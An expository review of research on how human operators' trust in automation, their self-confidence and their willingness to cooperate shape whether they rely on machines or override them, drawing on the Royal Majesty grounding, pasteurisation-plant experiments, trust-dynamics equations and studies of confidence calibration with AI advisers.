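# How Trust, Self-Confidence and Motivation to Cooperate Affect Whether People Rely on Automation or Override It

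## The choice between doing a task and leaving it to a machine

Automation is technology that gathers information, makes decisions or acts in place of a person. Examples include autopilots, smoke alarms and AI systems that flag tumours on scans. Often a person, called the operator, could do the task without the machine and has to choose, sometimes many times an hour, whether to do it or leave it to the machine. Since the 1980s, psychologists and engineers have tried to explain this choice by studying not only the machine but also how much operators trust it, how confident they are in their own ability and, more recently, whether they want to work with it at all.

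Several of the early experiments put people in charge of a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid such as milk enough to kill germs. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, gave operators a plant with three automatic controllers, which they could use or replace with manual control. The controllers sometimes failed, and some faults passed quickly while others continued. For example, the flow from a pump on automatic might go wrong for a moment and then recover. Taking over the pump requires attention that the rest of the plant may need, but leaving it on automatic risks another fault and a spoiled batch. An operator who takes over must also decide, some minutes later, whether to trust the controller again.

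In what engineers call supervisory control, an operator manages the automation that runs a process and decides how much of the job to do by hand. An active controller works the process directly, setting the pumps and watching the temperature respond. Supervising is probably easier most of the time, but it becomes difficult when the machine fails. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that operators who have to take over by hand usually do so because something has already gone wrong with the process, so the ordinary actions may not be enough. The operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, and may well have neither.

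### Who decides

How much choice the operator has depends on the system's design. Some automation is always present, and Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, calls it static. With a smoke alarm, for example, the designer has already set the task allocation (the division of work between person and machine), and nobody on shift turns the alarm on or off. The operator can still decide whether to act on the alarm, but cannot change who does the detecting.

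By contrast, the automation in the pasteurisation plant is discretionary, as is cruise control in a car. The operator can switch it on or off at will, and so decides from moment to moment whether to do the task or leave it to the machine. Most research on trust and self-confidence concerns discretionary automation, because that is where an operator's beliefs can most affect the choice.

Some systems, usually called adaptive automation, switch between manual and automatic control by themselves. A train-control system, for example, may let the driver run the train by hand until the train exceeds a limit, then apply the brakes. The allocation changes during the work, as it does in the pasteurisation plant, but it changes according to a rule that the designer wrote in advance. The driver can avoid triggering the rule but may have no other control over the change.

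Real equipment often mixes these arrangements. A ship's officers may choose to engage the autopilot, while the receiver that feeds it changes modes automatically. A finding about one arrangement may not hold for another. Patton notes that when automation is always present, the difficulty of the task and the accuracy of the machine both affect how much people depend on it. A small body of earlier work on automation that people switch on themselves suggested that neither factor affects reliance, but Patton's own experiments found that difficulty can.

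### Reliance, compliance and override

Operators rely on a machine when they leave it in control or act on its output. Patton calls this dependence. They override it when they reject its output or take back a task it was doing. Both are behaviours, so researchers can record them directly. In a self-driving car, for instance, researchers can log how often the driver turns the system on and how often the driver corrects its steering or braking. They cannot record trust this way, which is one reason studies that treat reliance as a measure of trust go wrong.

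In research on alarms, an operator who acts when an alarm sounds shows "compliance", and "reliance" has the narrower meaning of carrying on as normal because the alarm is silent. Patton follows this usage, which goes back to a 2004 paper by Meyer. The distinction is useful because different errors by the machine damage different behaviours. If an alarm misses real dangers, operators become less willing to treat its silence as a sign of safety. If it goes off for nothing, they respond more slowly when it sounds, and some stop responding. Neither term implies that the operator was right, so someone who evacuates a building for a false alarm has still complied.

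### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley popularised the terms "misuse", for relying on a machine when one should not, and "disuse", for failing to rely on it when one should.

The stock example of misuse is the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, described most fully in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board and an autopilot that steered by satellite position (GPS). About 52 minutes after departure, the cable connection to the GPS antenna separated. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, calculating the position from the ship's speed and heading without allowing for wind or current. It signalled this with a one-second series of chirps and two small abbreviations on a screen in the chart room, behind the officers' console.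 The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check whether the position data were valid, so it kept steering by them while the wind and sea slowly pushed the ship west-southwest.

The officers had several ways to find this out. They plotted the ship's position every hour, as the master required, but they took the position from the same GPS receiver, so the plot always agreed with the display. An alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning, but both now used the same speed and compass readings, so they never differed and the alarm never sounded. The ship also carried an independent radio receiver. The NTSB found that regular comparison with it should have exposed the error, but the second officer thought of it as a backup in case the GPS failed.

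That officer stood the last watch. An expected buoy did not appear, but he told the master that he had seen it, partly because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, and later blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports but took no action. At about 22:20 on 10 June the ship veered sharply and he switched to manual steering, the first time anyone had overridden the autopilot on the voyage. About five minutes later the ship ran aground some 17 miles from where the officers believed it to be, though nobody was hurt. The error had gone unnoticed for more than 34 hours, according to the NTSB.

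The NTSB investigators listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the probable causes. They suggested that the GPS had worked so well for three and a half years that the officers may have thought a second source of position unnecessary. They also blamed the cruise line for poor training and the manufacturers for the design of the bridge equipment. These failings are closer to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with the automation. The case is therefore a less clear example of overreliance than its reputation suggests. It is hard to doubt a machine when the sign of its failure lasts one second and occurs in another room. But the second officer could notice the missing buoy and the red lights without the GPS display, and his reliance on it at that point is difficult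 to excuse.

Disuse seldom leads to an accident report, because the harm is usually a missed benefit. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, give the example of paper mills that Shoshana Zuboff described in a 1988 book. Some operators there rejected automated controllers and so undermined the gains that the controllers could have brought. Zuboff interviewed many people whose workplaces had switched to computers, and some of their remarks appear in The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*. One compared the change to "driving down the highway with your lights out" while someone else worked the accelerator. Another said that if you do what the computer says, the computer is responsible. Neither remark is about the computer's accuracy. People can dislike handing over a task for reasons that better performance by the machine would not remove. Rejecting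 a controller counts as disuse only if the controller would have done the job well enough.

Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a danger is present in one of every 1,000 checks, and the alarm detects 99% of real dangers and goes off wrongly in only 1% of safe checks. Over 1,000 checks, it will give about one true alarm and ten false ones. An operator who learns to ignore it will be right about ten times out of eleven, but will miss the real danger it was installed to detect. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the alarm would then miss more real dangers.

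### Fitts's list and what it left out

Designers had an older way of thinking about how to divide tasks between people and machines. In 1951, ten psychologists planning research for American air traffic control compared what people could do better than the machines of the day with what the machines could do better than people (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*). Their comparison became famous as Fitts's list.

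| People were better at | Machines were better at |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
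| Inductive reasoning | Handling many different operations at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some entries are now out of date. Fitts and colleagues were comparing people with "present-day machines" and knew the comparison would change. They were also more cautious than the list suggests. They thought people were generally poor monitors, and warned against assuming that someone could watch a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down. They even proposed that engineers consider having machines monitor people instead. They also foresaw that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill at flying by hand.

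Even with updated entries, the list would not explain what an operator does. It is advice to a designer, who allocates the task once, in advance, based on how people and machines generally perform. The operator of the pasteurisation plant faces one particular controller, which worked a minute ago but may not be working now. Whether the operator or the controller would do the job better can change several times in an hour. The operator cannot be certain which is better, and has to act on beliefs about the controller and their own ability, both of which can be wrong.

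Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, studied operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant. The operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances spoiled their manual control. They kept going by hand even where this ended in a catastrophic failure of the simulated plant. If they had simply given each task to whichever party could do it better, they would have switched in both directions. Operators might have acted differently in a real plant, but this asymmetry in switching is hard to explain by the machine alone.

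Trust was the first operator attitude that researchers studied to fill this gap. According to Lee and See, Sheridan argued in 1975, and again with Hennessy in 1984, that trust might affect how people deal with automation just as it affects how they deal with one another. Muir developed the idea in the late 1980s and studied it in the laboratory, and Lee and Moray's work followed. Trust here means the attitude that a machine will help achieve the operator's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator who trusts a machine is more likely to leave it in control.

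Trust alone does not obviously explain why some people stay on manual control while the plant fails, since they may have trusted the automatic controller but had more confidence in themselves. Self-confidence is the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task without the machine, and it sets the standard the machine has to beat. Motivation to cooperate is the operator's willingness to share a task with the machine and to make the effort that sharing takes. An operator who lacks it may keep doing the task themselves even if they believe the machine is better at it.

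## What trust in automation is and how it changes

An operator may leave a pump on automatic because they trust the controller, because they are busy, or because a supervisor told them to. A useful definition of trust must distinguish it from the other reasons. Most researchers now use Lee and See's 2004 definition, in which trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine.

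### The parts of the definition

Researchers disagree most about whether to call trust an attitude. Some treat it as an expectation, others as a willingness to become vulnerable, and a few as the act of relying. Lee and See borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, an operator might believe that a pump controller has worked on 19 of its last 20 runs. Trust is the favourable feeling about the controller that comes from such beliefs, and it may or may not lead the operator to switch the controller on.

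People's feelings about automation can also differ from their beliefs about it. Lee and See quote a boiler operator, interviewed by Zuboff, who used to judge the boiler by its sound and the fire by its colour. After computerisation, the operator described feeling uncomfortable away from "these sights and smells", without saying that the new controls worked badly.

Victor Riley took a different view in 1994 and defined trust as the operator's estimate of the probability that the machine's next action will be correct. This makes trust a belief whose accuracy researchers can check, for example by comparing an estimate of 90% with how often the machine succeeds. Feelings aren't measured in percentages, but researchers who accept Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude still often compare trust ratings with reliability percentages. It is not clear what justifies this comparison.

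The reference to goals means that people always trust automation to do a particular thing. An operator may trust a controller to keep the flow steady but not to handle a blocked pipe. Someone who does not depend on the plant neither trusts nor distrusts its pumps.

Operators need trust only when they are uncertain what the machine will do. If a faulty pump always delivers 10% more than requested, an operator who knows this can ask for less. Lee and See report that small faults with unpredictable results lowered trust more than large constant ones, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

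Vulnerability means that the operator has something to lose. Laboratory experiments fit this part of the definition badly. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) used a simulated pasteurisation plant at the University of Tsukuba, and notes that participants knew nobody was in danger and their performance would bring no bonus or penalty. If the definition is applied strictly, such experiments measure something milder than trust. Lee and See answer this objection partly with field studies of ships, cockpits and process plants, where operators had more at stake and trust still seemed to matter.

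### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trustworthiness is how much a machine deserves to be trusted, regardless of what anyone believes about it. Trust and trustworthiness can diverge very quickly. When the antenna cable on the Royal Majesty came apart, the GPS position became untrustworthy within moments, but the officers kept trusting it for more than a day.

Trust also differs from reliance, so whether an operator uses automation is not a reliable sign of whether they trust it. An operator with a failing heater may distrust an unsteady pump controller but leave the pump on automatic because managing both by hand would be too much work. On a quiet shift, another operator may completely trust a controller that has never failed but still run the pump by hand, perhaps to stay in practice or because setting up the controller would take more effort than it saves.

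Trust and reliance generally rise together, but the strength of the link varies widely (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023, *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*). In Jieun Lee's experiment, the correlation between trust in the pump and time spent using automatic control was only 0.31.

### What trust is about

Bonnie Muir based her ideas about trust in machines on research on trust between people. In 1985 the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna argued that trust in close relationships develops in stages. A person first finds a partner's actions predictable, then sees the partner as dependable, and finally has faith in how the partner will behave in situations that have not yet arisen. Muir suggested that trust in a machine develops in the same order.

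She combined this with the work of the sociologist Bernard Barber, for whom trust consisted of three expectations: that the natural and moral order will persist, that others will be competent, and that they will put their duty to us before their own interests. Muir first wrote trust as the sum of these expectations, then proposed a version with weights and products. Leaving out persistence, it has this form:

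Trust = B₀ + B₁ × competence + B₂ × responsibility + B₃ × competence × responsibility

The weights B₁ and B₂ allow one expectation to count more than the other. The product allows the two expectations to interact, so that a machine's competence might add little to trust if the operator thinks it will not do its intended job. Muir offered this as a hypothesis, and the weights would have to come from data.

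Lee and See later sorted many such lists, including Muir's, under three headings that describe kinds of information about a machine.

| Basis of trust in Lee and See | Nearest term in Muir | What an operator might know about a pump controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance: what the automation does | Predictability | It has held the flow steady all week |
| Process: how it works | Dependability | It corrects the flow using a sensor, which suits this plant |
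| Purpose: why its designers built it | Faith | Its makers intended it for this kind of milk and this range of flows |

Purpose is harder to apply to machines than to people. A friend can be loyal, but a controller has no motives, so the operator judges its designers' intentions instead. The headings do improve on Muir's stages by implying no fixed order. An operator who has read the manual may know a controller's purpose before seeing it run, while a colleague may have watched it for months without knowing how it works. Lee and See expect trust to be more fragile when it rests on only one kind of information.

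Hoff and Bashir reviewed a further decade of experiments in 2015 and asked why trust varies. They call a person's lasting tendency to trust machines dispositional trust, and connect it with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the risk, the workload or the operator's mood. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system, including what people have heard before using it and what they find out during use. Hoff and Bashir count self-confidence among the influences on situational trust, which makes trust and self-confidence harder to compare because one is then a cause of the other.

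### Muir and Moray's faulty pump

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested Muir's ideas in two experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could set the feed pump by hand or leave it on automatic. Depending on the version of the plant, the pump delivered exactly the flow requested, erred by a constant amount, or erred unpredictably. The flow display could also be accurate or have either kind of error, which gave nine versions of the plant in all. Operators then rated the pump's competence, predictability, dependability and other qualities, as well as their overall trust in it.

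The operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered it significantly, even one that had no effect on the plant's output. This reaction is not obviously irrational, because a misbehaving pump tells the operator something about how it works, and an error that is harmless today may spoil a batch under other conditions. The reaction does harm if it leads the operator to give up a controller that was doing the job well enough.

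Distrust of one function of the pump spread to another function of the same pump, but not to an independent component or to other systems. Operators seem to have judged parts of the plant separately.

Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at the beginning, followed by dependability and finally predictability. This differed from the order Muir had predicted and was the reverse of the order in Rempel's couples. Lee and See suggest this was because the operators had read a description of what the automation was for, which gave them grounds for faith before they had any record of its performance.

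Jieun Lee's experiment at Tsukuba replicated this work with a newly programmed plant. Twelve male students had to keep the milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius. The plant recirculated colder milk and discarded hotter milk. The students trained for at least eight sessions and then ran each of the nine plants four times. Three students let the main vat run empty, which crashed the plant, so the analysis covers only the other nine.

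The results differed from those of Muir and Moray's original experiment in several ways. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage, from the first use of the automatic pump to the main experiment. Errors in the pump had no significant overall effect on trust, but errors in the display did. Mean trust was 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with an unpredictable one. The students left the pump on automatic 63.9% of the time, compared with 11.67% in the original experiment.

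Lee thinks that people who have grown up with automation may start by depending on it. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. The students found the manual task hard, and some could not tell that the pump had faults. Lee also had to guess some of the original plant's settings, and may have made the faults harder to notice. In both experiments, people who called the pump dependable also tended to call it predictable, so the ratings overlap heavily, and with nine people a small change in the data could change which rating ranks first. It is probably safest to conclude that trust does not develop in a standard order. Jieun Lee's results give little reason to doubt that visible errors can damage trust.

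### A model of trust over time

Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment followed trust from one trial to the next, whereas Muir and Moray compared different plants. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that operators in the 1992 experiment controlled two pumps and a heater for 60 trials over three days. The first ten trials were training. A pump failed to respond accurately on trial 26 and again on trial 40. Operators rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial, and the ratings rose gradually while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

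Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings:

Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t−1) + A₁ P(t) + A₁φ₂ P(t−1) + A₂ F(t) + A₂φ₃ F(t−1) + a(t)

Here t is the current trial and t−1 the one before it. The term φ₁ Trust(t−1) is the part of the previous trial's trust that carries over. P is the plant's performance, which Lee and Moray measured as output divided by input, and A₁ is the weight operators give it. F represents a fault and A₂ is its weight, which is negative if faults lower trust. The constants φ₂ and φ₃ adjust for performance and faults on the previous trial, beyond what the carried-over trust reflects. The last term, a(t), is random variation that the other terms do not explain.

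Because part of trust carries over from one trial to the next, a fault affects trust for several trials. In a hypothetical case where φ₁ is 0.7 and φ₃ is zero, a single fault that lowers trust by two points on the ten-point scale still lowers it by 1.4 points one trial later, then by about 1.0, then by 0.7. The effect is largest at first and shrinks by the same proportion each trial. Good performance carries over in the same way, so a run of successes raises trust gradually until it levels off.

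The model has separate terms for faults and performance, so a fault can lower trust even if output stays the same. This agrees with Muir and Moray's finding.

The equation goes back only one trial because adding the trial before that did not improve the fit. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) attributes this explanation to Moray. Older events still count, but only through their effect on the previous trial's trust. To predict fighter pilots' trust, Raeth and Reising added a longer history and a term for danger. They based these additions on the research literature rather than data on pilots, so their version is more of a proposal than a finding.

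The original equation also warrants caution. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that Lee and Moray did not explain why the influences on trust should add up, and that the equation may apply only to experiments like theirs. It also implies that trust returns to its old level once the faults stop and performance recovers, but in the experiment trust did not fully recover. Lee and See suggest that operators who have switched a pump to manual can no longer see whether its controller works, so they have no new successes to learn from. A small difference in trust can then grow, because an operator who starts on automatic sees the controller succeed and trusts it more, while one who starts on manual gets no such evidence.

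When a fault continues, trust falls at first, but it can begin to recover while the fault is still there, once operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. The number of faults alone would not predict this recovery.

### Why failures weigh more than successes

Lee and Moray's operators saw new faults in only two of 50 trials, so their trust might have fallen sharply because the faults were rare. Yang and colleagues tested this with a less reliable automated aid, which was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant. Seventy-five adults looked at 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they tried to identify which of two pictures they had seen before. On each trial they made a choice, received the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

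| Person's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When the person's own answers were the same, bad advice lowered trust two and a half to three times as much as good advice raised it. This held even though some participants saw a dozen failures in 40 trials.

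Arithmetic can explain part of why a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. Suppose someone has seen an aid succeed 70 times in 100 and estimates its reliability from that record alone. Another success raises their estimate by 0.3 of a percentage point, while a failure lowers it by 0.7, because they already mostly expected a success. If the aid has succeeded 90 times in 100, a failure changes the estimate nine times as much as a success.

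But if people simply kept score, failures would lower trust much more among users of the most reliable aid, and Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes in trust. With only 75 people in three groups, they could have missed one. Still, other explanations seem necessary. A failure usually does more harm than a success does good, especially in a plant where it spoils a batch. People may also expect machines to be perfect, and Lee and See cite evidence that those who do are quicker to abandon a machine after its first mistakes.

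The table supports the idea that the consequences of an aid's error affect trust. Trust fell by 3.7 points when people kept their right answer despite bad advice, and by 5.0 when they gave it up for the aid's wrong one. The aid had made the same error in both cases. Operators therefore judge a machine partly by results that also depend on their own actions.

The effect also depends on whether the person would have succeeded alone. Good advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a person's wrong answer but by only 1.2 when it confirmed a right one, a clear difference. Yang and colleagues also expected bad advice to lower trust more when the person already had the right answer. The average drop was larger in that case, at 5.0 points against 4.2, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.07).

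If people judge a machine partly against their own performance, a change in their self-confidence may change their trust in the machine, and vice versa. This would complicate theories that treat trust and self-confidence as separate quantities, as Lee and Moray did when they compared the two in 1994.

### When a machine gets better or worse

In most of these experiments, the machine's reliability was fixed apart from occasional faults. Real systems can wear out, and those that learn from data can improve. Researchers in Canada studied both kinds of change in an online experiment, using an aid that advised people whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares. The task was difficult because the split was 51 to 49 and the image appeared for only 1.2 seconds. Over 300 trials, in six blocks of 50, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for 53 people and fell from 100% to 50%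 for 45 others. Participants rated their trust every ten trials.

As expected, trust fell among those whose aid got worse, though after a delay. But it also fell among those whose aid got better, who by the last block trusted perfect advice less than the useless advice they had started with. The researchers then recruited 49 more people and gave them an aid that began at 70% reliability and reached 100% in the fourth block. This time trust rose with reliability until it levelled off.

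A bad start therefore seems to do lasting harm. Lee and Moray's equation would not predict this, because in it the influence of early failures fades and a long run of perfect advice should restore trust. However, the researchers never told participants whether they or the aid had been right. Participants could judge the aid only against their own impression of a nearly even image, so they may not have noticed that the aid had improved. An operator in a plant would normally see the results. The comparison between starting at 50% and at 70% is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers collected the groups separately and did not assign people at random.

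The group that started at 50% became more accurate as the aid improved, even while their trust declined, so they were presumably following its advice at least some of the time. Trust also matched reliability more closely among people who were more confident in their own ability, perhaps because they felt better able to tell when the aid was wrong.

### Measuring trust

All these results depend on how researchers measure trust, and different methods do not give very consistent results. One common questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, asks people to rate 12 statements. Some concern reliability and dependability. Others concern whether the system is deceptive or behaves in an "underhanded manner", which suits a colleague better than a machine such as a pump. Another concerns familiarity, but people can be very familiar with a machine that they distrust. The questionnaire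 is also too long to repeat after every trial, so researchers usually give it at the end and miss how trust changes during the experiment.

A single rating takes a few seconds, so researchers can repeat it dozens of times, but they can't tell from it whether someone doubts a machine's performance, its process or its purpose. Yang and colleagues asked people for a single rating after each trial, then gave them both Jian's questionnaire and one adapted from Muir and Moray. The average scores, all out of 100, were as follows.

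| Reliability of the aid | Single rating after the last trial | Jian questionnaire | Muir and Moray questionnaire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

The single rating differs by 17 points between the aids with 70% and 80% reliability, while the Jian score differs by less than four. None of these numbers is evidence that people trusted the aid too much or too little, because a score of 65 for an aid that is right 90% of the time may reflect distrust or only the wording of the questions.

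Researchers can record eye movements continuously, without interrupting the work to ask questions. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, so more time spent looking at a controller's display may indicate distrust. But an operator may also ignore the pump because the heater needs attention, or watch the pump closely out of curiosity. Skin conductance and brain activity can likewise change for reasons other than trust. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues consider such measures promising for following trust in real time, but warn that their meaning depends heavily on the task, so researchers need either a tightly controlled experiment or a lot of manual work to interpret them.

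## What self-confidence is and how it differs from skill

Self-confidence is an operator's belief in their own ability to do a particular task without the machine, so it can vary from task to task. At the pasteurisation plant, someone might feel sure they can keep the flow steady by hand but doubt they can control the heater. The belief can also be hard to check, because an operator who has left the pump on automatic for an hour cannot see how well they would have run it themselves.

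### A belief about one task

Skill is how well the operator can do the task, and researchers can measure it by counting the operator's errors without the machine. They measure self-confidence by asking people how confident they are. For example, in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people "How confident are you in planning this event?" on a scale from 1 to 7 before having them plan events such as a work retreat.

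Self-efficacy, a term from the psychologist Albert Bandura, is a person's belief that they can do what a situation demands. Questionnaires on general self-efficacy cover coping with problems of all kinds, so someone who scores high may still know that they are bad at operating a particular pump. A newer scale measures AI self-efficacy, which *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes as people's belief in their ability to use and interact with AI. This also differs from confidence in doing a task oneself, because a person can be very good at getting a chatbot to do work that they couldn't do alone.

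Certainty about a single answer is closer to self-confidence, and many experiments use it as a measure of self-confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked people to predict whether a stranger earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts such as age, education and occupation. People marked on a slider how sure they were of each prediction, and the researchers averaged the ratings over each set of 40. That average is a reasonable measure of self-confidence when the cases are similar. But a doctor may be certain about one obvious fracture and still think they are poor at reading X-rays. Certainty about the case probably matters more when the doctor is deciding whether to accept one piece of advice. When an operator is deciding whether to let automation run a pump for the next hour, their belief about their overall ability probably matters more.

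### How closely it follows skill

According to Patton, a 1995 study by Victor Riley found no correlation between how accurately people worked by hand and how much they used the automation. If operators knew their own skill and acted on it, those who did worst by hand would use automation most.

This does not prove that people misjudged themselves. Patton suggests that they may have, but also that operators often can't tell how much the automation is helping or whether it has failed. Parasuraman and Riley noted that people differ widely in how they use automation, and these differences can hide a weak correlation.

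Comparing confidence directly with accuracy is a better test. Before Li and colleagues' 270 participants had seen any AI predictions, the correlation between their self-confidence and their accuracy was only 0.17. The true link between confidence and skill may be somewhat stronger, because luck in the accuracy scores weakens the measured correlation. For people who are right about 64% of the time, luck alone would typically move a score on 40 questions by seven or eight percentage points.

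Patton cites earlier research in which people were often overconfident, especially on difficult tasks. This is partly arithmetic, because someone who feels 75% sure of everything will be overconfident by 15 points on a task where they are right 60% of the time, and underconfident by 15 points where they are right 90% of the time. This is a problem for automation because people may overrate themselves most on the tasks where they most need help.

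Overconfidence can persist despite experience. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* cites two studies by Heck and colleagues (2025) in which tournament chess players remained overconfident after years of precise, public feedback.

A common measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy is the expected calibration error, which both Li and colleagues and Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, used. Researchers sort a person's answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

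ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose someone gives ten answers at 60% confidence and gets six right, then gives ten at 90% and gets seven right. The gaps are 0 and 0.2, so the error is 0.1. A low error is not always useful. Someone who reports 64% confidence in every answer and gets 64% of them right has an error of zero, but can't tell which answers are wrong.

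People do not seem to notice when their confidence is badly calibrated. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, people who received no help with calibration had the largest calibration error of four groups, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than the two groups that calibration had helped rated theirs.

### Practice, feedback and lost practice

Doing a task by hand gives operators evidence about their own ability, and the timing seems to matter. Patton reports that Moray, Inagaki and Itoh found in 2000 that operators felt more self-confident if they worked by hand before using the automation than if they started with the automation. One plausible explanation is that operators who start with the automation then compare their own first attempts with a machine that already works. The order effect may not be general, since a 2003 experiment by de Vries and colleagues, as Patton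 describes it, appears to suggest the opposite.

Self-confidence also responds to feedback, rising after success and falling after failure. But an operator who leaves the task to the automation gets no feedback on their own performance, just as one who works by hand gets none on the automation's. Someone who has used an autopilot for years may therefore base their self-confidence on a memory of how well they used to steer.

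Meanwhile their skill may have declined. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 354 people solved 15 fraction problems. One group of 191 people had an AI assistant for some of the problems and could ask it for the answer. When they had to work without it, they performed worse than the group that had never had it and were more willing to skip problems, although skipping earned them nothing. This effect appeared after minutes of use, and years of reliance on a machine could do more damage or a different kind of damage.

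It is less clear whether self-confidence falls along with skill. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026), which concerns students who have AI write their emails, argues that a student whose email gets a warm reply learns that the system writes good emails, and becomes more confident in using it but not in writing. Other research suggests that people credit themselves with some of the AI's success. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review, describes a study of chatbots that encouraged people to reflect on their health. Afterward, users overestimated their ability to diagnose themselves and delayed seeking medical help.

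### Whether trust and self-confidence are independent

Trust and self-confidence are separate beliefs in that an operator can trust both the automation and themselves, only one of them, or neither. But the two beliefs often change at the same time, because the operator learns about both from the same events.

In Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition experiment, people chose between only two pictures, so once they learned whether their final choice was right, they could also tell whether their first choice and the aid's advice had been right. When the person and the aid disagreed, one of them had to be wrong, so evidence for one counted against the other. When they agreed, the result counted the same way for both. Agreement was more common in Li and colleagues' experiment, where people agreed with the AI from the start on about 69% of predictions when it acted as an adviser. Self-confidence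 and trust in the AI could therefore rise together on most trials and move in opposite directions on the rest.

Results are harder to interpret when a person and a machine produce them jointly. Chong, Zhang and colleagues studied this with chess in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (2022). Their dataset, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022), covers 100 people who each solved 30 puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and learned how good it was. They then rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. The AI's suggestions were 80% accurate in one part of the experiment and 20% accurate in the other, and the order depended on the group.

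When the AI was poor, people made more bad final moves and their self-confidence fell. Chong and colleagues conclude that people often blamed themselves for the AI's errors. They then relied more on the AI, which led to more errors and lowered their self-confidence further. The feedback probably encouraged this self-blame, because it was about the move the person made, even if the AI had suggested it. An operator in this position has lost self-confidence because of the AI's errors, even though their own skill has not changed.

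People do not always blame themselves. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, gave 342 students reasoning tasks to do alone, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and a short prompt to reflect before the final answer. Using ChatGPT raised students' confidence in their final answers and was also associated with a self-serving bias, in which people credit themselves for success and blame something else for failure. The bias was twice as strong without the reflection prompt as with it. Ren asked students directly about responsibility, whereas Chong and colleagues seem to have inferred blame from changes in confidence, so the two results may conflict less than they appear to. People might blame the AI when asked and still feel less sure of their next move.

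A machine can also change people's self-confidence even when they don't find out whether their answers were right. In a study by Li and colleagues, participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and gave a confidence figure with each prediction, averaging 80.4%. One group used the AI as an adviser. In another, the final answer came from whichever was more confident, the person or the AI. In the third, the AI decided and the person only watched. Half of each group learned after every prediction whether it was right.

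People's confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's average once they began to see its figures, and it stayed closer to that average after the AI had gone. The arrangement made no significant difference, so watching was enough. Their accuracy did not change significantly, and the weak correlation between confidence and accuracy disappeared:

| Stage | Correlation between self-confidence and accuracy |
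| --- | --- |
| Alone, before the AI | 0.17 |
| With the AI | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Alone, after the AI | 0.03 (not significant) |

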